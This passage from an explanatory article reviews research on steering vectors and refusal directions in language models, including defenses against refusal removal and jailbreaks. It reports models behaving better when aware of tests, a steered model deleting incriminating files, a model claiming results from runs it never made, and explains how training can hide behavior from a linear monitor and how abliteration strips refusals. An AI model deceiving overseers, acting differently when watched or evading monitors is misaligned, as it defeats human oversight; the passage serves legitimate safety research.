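| Staged temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the staged temptations and over 40% of the sabotage tests. The most effective vectors therefore closed most of the gap between the two models in the staged temptations but very little of it in the sabotage tests. Anthropic concludes that the newer model's good behavior depends partly on awareness of being tested.

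Steering along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model isn't enough by itself to cause them. The random features had the same length as the other features, but Anthropic did not match the lengths of the vectors from contrasting descriptions, so the control is weaker for those vectors. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning. Anthropic notes that steering may have made the model act without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

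Steering shows that these vectors can affect behavior, but not how much they affect it when the model isn't steered. Anthropic examined 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model and found that the features' activity only weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. The features may therefore account for only a small share of the ordinary variation in behavior, even though steering along them has a visible effect.

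In audits of later models, steering against evaluation awareness had modest effects, mostly on how readily the model helped with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this steering made the model somewhat more cooperative with harmful system prompts and misuse. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports the same pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

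These results may mean that the models behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, as Anthropic suggested for Opus 4.6, a model may recognize misuse partly by noticing that a situation looks staged, and it may notice the same signs in real attempts. If so, it would be hard to remove test awareness without weakening a legitimate defense. The same problem could arise outside Anthropic's models, since *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness in open-weight models can change their compliance with harmful requests.

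Steering can also help find the cause of a failure that an audit has detected. Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions while working on tasks. *Section 4b* of the same online summary reports that steering with vectors for calm, pleasant emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering with vectors for frustration or for a cautious, perfectionist persona had the opposite effect. In unsteered runs, high positive emotion and low rigor also preceded destructive actions.

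An auditor can use a single direction only to check for something they already have in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a more open-ended method, in which a separate network turns an activation into a plain-language description. In one session, an early version of the model wrote that its new strategy for a browser game had won "in my runs", although it could not run the game. The descriptions indicated that it was inventing the experiment. Nobody can check such a description directly against what a model believes, so a known direction remains useful for testing a specific suspicion.

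### Variation between traits and inputs

As Buchan notes, Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effectiveness of steering varies greatly from one input to another and often does not carry over to new kinds of input. Steering can therefore improve the average result while having no effect on many inputs.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much steerability varies between traits. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had gpt-oss-20b score the responses from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added at most 10 points, steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10, and intractable otherwise.

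| | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

Adding persona vectors noticeably strengthened about half the traits in one model and a third in the other. Many of the remaining traits already had high scores, so they had little room to rise. The researchers didn't test whether subtracting a vector would weaken a natural trait, which is often what a developer would want to know.

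The researchers could not extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the examples. However, a vector extracted from a fine-tuned version still brought out the trait in the original model. An auditor's failure to extract a direction therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

Steering several traits at once is harder. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. When both traits were steerable, adding their vectors sometimes weakened both compared with steering each alone. So a developer can't assume that corrections that work separately will also work together.

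Steering also has to be weak enough to keep the model's answers coherent. When Tang and colleagues subtracted persona vectors from the original models at run time, trait scores fell below 6% and the answers generally remained coherent. But for hallucination in Llama, the strongest setting lowered the coherence score to 40%.

### Harmless traits that affect refusal

Even when steering has the intended effect, it may change how readily a model assists with misuse, because the steering vector v may overlap with the refusal direction r. If v has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.3 with r, adding v at strength 1.5 lowers the activation's coordinate along r by 4.5, whatever trait v is meant to represent.

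In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed vectors for behaviors such as hallucination, openness and self-awareness, then measured how often the steered models answered harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Steering typically changed that rate by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but with one it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50.

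The names of the traits were a poor guide to the effect. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs made them safer. The overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a line

change in success rate per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

On one of the jailbreaks, cosine similarity explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five models, but only 2% in the smallest. In the 32-billion-parameter model, γ₁ was about −193, so a vector whose cosine similarity was 0.1 lower would raise the success rate by about 19 more points per unit of strength. However, the statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, and cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths, which also determine how far the vectors move the refusal coordinate.

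The overlap may not be the whole cause of the side effect. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along r before steering with it, the average change in success rate fell by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

A simple calculation shows how overlap with r could be a good predictor even though removing r repairs little. Suppose refusal depends on another direction, whose cosine similarity with r is c. By the formula from the previous section, removing r leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the push along that other direction. If c is 0.45, about 80% of the push remains. Overlap with r could still predict well if vectors that overlap more with one direction also overlap more with the other. The overlap is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute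 to measure, but removing it doesn't make a vector safe.

Steering models to be more helpful can cause the same problem. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to comply with harmless requests made every model tested refuse harmful ones less often. Steering models to answer in JSON, a common data format, also reduced refusals, but by less.

### Prompts, training and other alternatives

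The obvious alternative to steering is prompting, which requires no access to activations and uses instructions that anyone can read afterwards. Li and colleagues cite comparisons that cast doubt on whether steering has practical advantages over prompting. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both short and long conversations. A prompt can also act through routes that an experimenter hasn't identified, as Llama-2's safety prompt did after Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction. The main weakness of a prompt is that its effect depends on how the model interprets it, so a user can try to get around it with arguments.

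Prompts can replace preventative steering. In inoculation prompting, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarizes, the training prompts explicitly request the bad behavior that appears in the data, such as cheating on programming tests. The model then doesn't learn to cheat when it isn't asked to. Both methods supply the cause of the behavior from outside the parameters during training, so training doesn't have to build it into them. Inoculation prompting needs no vector, but both methods require developers to know what is wrong with the data.

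Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it needs no intervention at run time, but it can also have large side effects. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without steering, using datasets that weren't meant to affect refusal. The model gave harmful answers about seven times as often after training on data containing hallucinations as after training on data containing sycophancy.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do this, and an early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of expert attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. None of the published tests of steering as a safeguard described in this section comes close to that. But a filter can't correct a subtle trait such as sycophancy as easily, because there may be no single sentence to block.

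Some methods change activations outside the residual stream. *Contrastive Neuron Attribution*, from Nous Research, compares two sets of prompts, selects the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differ most, and ablates them. It reportedly removes the behavior without lowering benchmark scores and remains stable at strengths where adding a vector to the residual stream begins to damage the output. Choosing individual entries makes more sense inside an MLP than in the residual stream, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so one can't rotate its activations freely. More elaborate methods aren't always better. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page on interpretability, points out that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on the steering benchmark AxBench.

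### Training against a monitored direction

Developers who have a working monitor may be tempted to use it in training too, by penalizing the model whenever the coordinate indicates deception or sycophancy. Whether the monitor still works after this training depends on how fully its direction mediates the behavior.

Let w be the direction the monitor reads, and b the direction that later layers use to produce the behavior. Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is c. The penalty rewards any change that lowers the coordinate along w. The smallest change that lowers it by 1 while leaving the coordinate along b untouched is

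δ = −(w − c b) / (1 − c²)

which has length 1/√(1 − c²). If c is 0.6, the length is 1.25, so hiding the behavior from the monitor requires hardly more change than lowering the coordinate directly. If c is 0.99, the length is about 7. If c is 1, no such change exists, and the model can satisfy the penalty only by reducing the behavior itself or by finding another mechanism for it.

Incomplete mediation is therefore harmless to a monitor only as long as nobody trains the model against that monitor. A coordinate that is a by-product of sycophancy may detect it very well at first, but training can remove the by-product and leave the sycophancy. Full mediation offers some protection but no guarantee, because training can change which direction the later layers use. Something similar can happen with written reasoning. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning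 Models* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that optimizing a model's reasoning may fail to prevent misbehavior and may teach the model to hide its intent.

Less direct uses of a monitor also weaken it. Suppose developers screen a dataset with 1,000 flattering responses and remove the 900 with the highest sycophancy scores. The remaining 100 are the ones the direction failed to detect, so any flattery the model learns from them may also escape the monitor. Choosing between several trained versions of a model by their monitor readings creates the same bias, because it favors versions whose bad behavior the monitor can't detect.

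Developers therefore need at least one measurement that plays no part in training. Du and colleagues penalized changes in the refusal coordinate during fine-tuning, so independent evidence that the model was still safe had to come from something other than a stable coordinate, such as the model's responses to harmful requests. A second direction kept only for evaluation might also work, if training against the first doesn't change it too. Wollschläger and colleagues' experiment with refusal directions showed that making the two directions perpendicular isn't enough to ensure this.

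## Single directions as a weakness in safety training

Reading or changing a coordinate requires access to a model's activations, and someone with that access can also use it to undo safety training. The risk from a single refusal direction therefore depends mainly on who holds the model's weights (its parameters).

### Who can reach the activations

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users only exchange text with it. The developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel article on terrorist misuse of AI. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies of it.

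People with access to a model's weights can often remove most of its refusals with few resources. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer models were not uniformly more resistant. The weakness also affects agents, which are models that act through tools. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents* reports that an edited agent could complete harmful tasks. However, *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) describes a study by David and Gervais in which performance rose in some model families and fell in others.

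Users of a hosted model can't edit its activations directly, but they can influence them through their prompts. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) examined four kinds of jailbreak in three open-weight models. Successful jailbreaks shifted the activations along the refusal direction, away from refusal, much more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the activations' coordinate along this direction to its average for the same requests without the jailbreak, most of the attacks stopped working. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because raising the coordinate can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga. Together, the results still make it likely that jailbreaks work partly by lowering the coordinate.

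A host therefore can't assume that the refusal coordinate will rise whenever someone asks for something harmful, but it can monitor the activations and intervene. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defense that combines a detector with the refusal direction while the model is running. It lowered the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 98.2% to 3.3%, though someone with the weights could run the model without this defense. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal rates fall once models have tools, so hosts of agents especially need such defenses.

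The developer of an open-weight model can't count on refusal, monitoring or steering to keep working in copies that other people run. The limits of the model's abilities do carry over, at least until someone trains it further. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers still has the same control over its users as any other host. A hosted model loses its protection if its weights get out, and Labunets considers both theft and compromised insiders realistic threats.

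### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues wanted a model that would keep refusing after losing its refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. They also included 150 harmless requests that look harmful. During training, they removed the refusal feature on a random share p of the harmful requests, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it:

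loss = p × (refusal loss with the feature removed) + (1 − p) × (refusal loss with it intact) + (loss on harmless requests)

Training can rotate the direction, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps. The method is a form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained under simulated attacks. Other forms search for a damaging prompt or perturbation at each step, which takes far more computation.

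The table shows results before and after training. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | Harmful answers, feature removed | Harmful answers, prompts rewritten by another model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
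| Gemma-7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point, and conversation scores fell slightly. Some of the gain came from ordinary additional refusal training. Training on the same data without any removal lowered Gemma's figure in the first column to 44.2%, about two thirds of the way to the final result. It lowered Llama's figure only to 50.8%, so nearly all of Llama's gain came from the simulated damage.

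Some of the prompt attacks searched for wording that worked on the trained models. The edit to the activations removed only one refusal feature per layer, so it did not go much beyond the damage the models had trained on. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a model can have several independent refusal directions, so a defense against losing one may not protect the others. Some attacks still succeeded by moving the conversation into another language or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because the instructions they used to compute the refusal feature were too uniform.

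A later version, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report about 95% fewer successful attacks across four model families. They computed the direction once, before training, because recomputing it gave unstable results. Training might therefore move refusal to a new direction that is never removed during training. They tested attacks that remove the refusal direction but left fine-tuning attacks out of scope.

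*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) gave Yu and colleagues' method a harder test on Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers counted how many directions an attacker had to remove before the model clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. The count was 4 for the original model, 9 after one pass of adversarial training and 12 after three. The one-pass version also kept its refusal rate on harmful requests above 30% against attacks optimized for it. But the two trained versions refused 23.8% and 21.2% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original.

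This over-refusal is much greater than Yu and colleagues reported. Merchan and colleagues used a smaller model, changed all of its parameters rather than training a small add-on, and did not describe adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. In a separate experiment, they also trained the model to match the original's output probabilities, to prevent over-refusal. Refusal of harmless requests fell to 1.6%, and the model still refused 77.6% of harmful ones with one direction removed. However, its MMLU score was 3.7 points below the original's. None of the combinations in that experiment met all of the researchers' criteria for safety, selectivity and ability.

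A model that still refuses after one direction is removed hasn't necessarily spread refusal over many. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. Merchan and colleagues found signs of a similar shift with their own training method, which penalizes differences between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. With one search method, an attacker had to remove 11 directions from the trained model, compared with 4 from the original. With a broader search, removing 3 was enough for the trained model, but the attack on the original failed even after 20, so which model was harder to attack depended on the search method. In a small Qwen model, the same training made refusal slightly easier to remove.

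### Longer and more varied refusals

Labunets attributes the concentration of refusal partly to stock openings such as "I'm sorry". Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues had earlier tried a remedy based on a similar idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They used GPT-4o to write refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason, so the opening words vary with the topic.

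They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and two Qwen2.5 models on 4,289 harmful requests with these longer refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions. They then removed the refusal direction and asked 550 harmful questions. The original models refused only 14 to 21% of them, but the fine-tuned models refused 91 to 97%.

Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made ordinary text slightly harder for the models to predict. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned Llama model, as an attacker would, lowered its MMLU score by another 4.6 points and left 89% of its answers coherent, while the original model's answers all stayed coherent. The smaller Qwen model also lost about 5 points, but the larger one lost only half a point, so the defense does not reliably make removal damaging.

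The study doesn't report how often the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, which was the largest drawback of adversarial training. It also has no control group trained on the same number of short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from extra refusal training. Merchan and colleagues' results suggest that extra training alone does little, since ordinary fine-tuning raised their count only from 4 directions to 5. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave the harmless overview without declining could still count as having refused.

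Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction reduced this distance by 38% in the original small Qwen model but by only 13% in the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the refusal signal occupies more dimensions after fine-tuning. The Llama figures complicate this explanation. After removal, the distance was 83 in the original model, which mostly complied, and 61 in the fine-tuned model, which mostly refused. Distances in two different models aren't strictly comparable, but separation alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

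They tried every candidate direction in the fine-tuned models, one at a time. This partly adapts the attack to the defense, but it doesn't test removing several directions at once. If longer refusals only spread the signal over a few directions, a more persistent attacker could presumably remove them all.

### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

*HARC* changes the geometry in the opposite way, by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions. This is meant to ensure that either signal leads to refusal. Of the three jailbreaks the researchers examined, one lowered the refusal signal in the prompt, another lowered the harmfulness signal, and a third, which disguises requests as programming tasks, lowered both. Models often detected the harm once they had begun writing the answer, but by then they were already set to comply.

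Let p_h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the user's request and the harmfulness direction. Let p_r be the similarity between the activation at the end of the whole prompt and the refusal direction. During fine-tuning, the penalties are

harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − p_h) + max(0, 0.5 − p_r)

harmless request: max(0, p_h) + max(0, p_r)

A disguised harmful request with p_h = 0.4 and p_r = 0 has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, mostly because the refusal signal is missing. The researchers apply similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests the same.

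They trained four models and tested each with four kinds of jailbreak. A judge rated how harmful the answers were, here on a scale from 0 to 1. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

| Model | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Refused on XSTest | Refused on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
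| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

General ability hardly changed. Over-refusal mostly fell in the small models but rose in both large ones. On CoCoNot, the largest Qwen model refused more than five times as many harmless requests as before. The programming disguise remained the most effective attack because the prompt contained so little of either signal that training had little to strengthen.

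The coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. On three of the jailbreaks, training without the coupling penalties lowered the small Llama model's score from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding them lowered it further to 0.12. About 70% of the reduction therefore came from ordinary refusal training that also preserved the model's answers to harmless requests. In the small Qwen model, that share was about half. The coupling did more to prevent over-refusal. Adding it reduced Qwen's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 9.6% to 2.6%.

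*HARC* assumes an attacker who can only write prompts. The researchers did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defense, and they say such tests are needed before making strong claims about real use. They did test an attacker who has the weights, and a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples undid the protection. An earlier defense that alters more of the residual stream lasted about two and a half times as long. The researchers explain that *HARC* changes only a small region of activation space, which limits side effects but also leaves an attacker little to undo.

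Coupling could also make refusal easier to remove by editing activations, although *HARC* doesn't report a test of this. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the layers it had targeted. By the earlier formula for ablation, removing the refusal direction would remove 1% of the harmfulness signal if the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.1, but 64% if it were 0.8. A single edit could therefore weaken both signals in an open-weight model, though not in a hosted one, where users can't remove directions.

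None of these tests of Yu and colleagues' method, longer refusals or *HARC* used a reasoning model. In such a model, part of a direction's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning, so a defense would have to protect the reasoning too.

### Decisions about releasing weights

Some people may think the refusal direction adds little to the risk of open weights, because anyone with the weights could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. *HARC*'s rapid failure under fine-tuning supports this view, as does the finding that even benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal. The opposing view is that editing a direction makes safeguards significantly easier to remove. It requires no training on harmful answers and leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

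The difference in cost matters less than it first appears, because once one person has removed the safeguards and published the model, everyone else can download it, whichever method that person used. Young notes that people have already published many edited models. Cost would matter most for a model so large that few people could afford to fine-tune it. But CTC Sentinel reports that removing refusal from frontier models has uncertain results and often makes the model worse.

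Still, the finding suggests something that fine-tuning alone did not show, that models built to resist harmful fine-tuning may remain vulnerable to refusal removal. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that these defenses assume an attacker has to teach the model new harmful behavior, when pretrained models already contain much harmful knowledge. An attacker may only have to stop the model from withholding it. According to Young's review, refusal removal succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B models with such defenses, compared with 99% without any. Some newer defenses plant decoy directions to mislead attackers, but Young warns that these may lose their value against methods that don't depend on finding a direction.

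A more resistant model may also take only slightly more computation to attack. Merchan and colleagues say that raising the number of directions from one to several is not a large computational barrier for someone who has the weights. Because nobody can recall a released model, its defenses have to withstand every method that people invent later.

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should assume that somebody will remove refusal, and ask what the model could do without it. Removing refusal makes a model more willing to comply but adds little to its ability. In one security test that Young cites, it raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. The refusal direction is a poor reason to withhold a model that would give users little dangerous help once edited. If the edited model would give them a lot, the developer shouldn't release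 it just because its defense has withstood the attacks known today. The two views lead to the same decision here because both imply that refusal won't protect an open-weight model for long.

### Whether spreading refusal would hinder monitoring

A commenter on *Applying refusal vector ablation to a Llama 3 70b agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single refusal direction puts interpretability in conflict with safety from malicious users. The only remedy the commenter could think of was to train models so that refusal becomes muddled, which would take away one of researchers' few insights into how models work.

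An idealized case shows when this trade-off would arise. Suppose there are 16 kinds of harmful request, and each raises the coordinate along its own direction by 8. The 16 directions are perpendicular, and random variation along each has a standard deviation of 1. The difference-in-means direction points equally along all 16, so a harmful request has a coordinate of only 8/√16 = 2 along it. Removing that direction leaves about 97% of the length of each request's signal, so refusal is hard to remove. But a monitor that uses only that direction would rank a harmful request above a harmless one about 92% of the time, instead of almost always.

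A monitor that read all 16 coordinates and raised an alarm when any exceeded 5 would still make almost no mistakes, so spreading the signal doesn't necessarily hide the information. But it makes a monitor harder to build, because the developer needs examples of each kind of harm, and a new kind might go unnoticed.

Merchan and colleagues' results suggest that even a single direction can keep working well as a monitor. In every version of their Llama model, including the adversarially trained ones, the best probe detected harmful requests with about 99% accuracy. A model has to represent harm somehow to refuse selectively. However, their model had only a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

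The commenter's concern applies better to explaining refusal than to detecting harm. If refusal depended on a dozen directions that varied between requests, researchers could still build a harm detector, but they would have more trouble predicting the effects of an intervention or noticing that training had changed the mechanism.

The developers who would benefit from spreading refusal across several directions are often different from those who would monitor it. A company that hosts its model monitors it, and users can't remove directions, so the company can leave refusal concentrated in one direction unless it fears theft of the weights. A developer that releases the weights has more reason to spread refusal but can't monitor other people's copies. The trade-off is hardest to avoid for a company that does both, because the same training has to serve the hosted and released versions.
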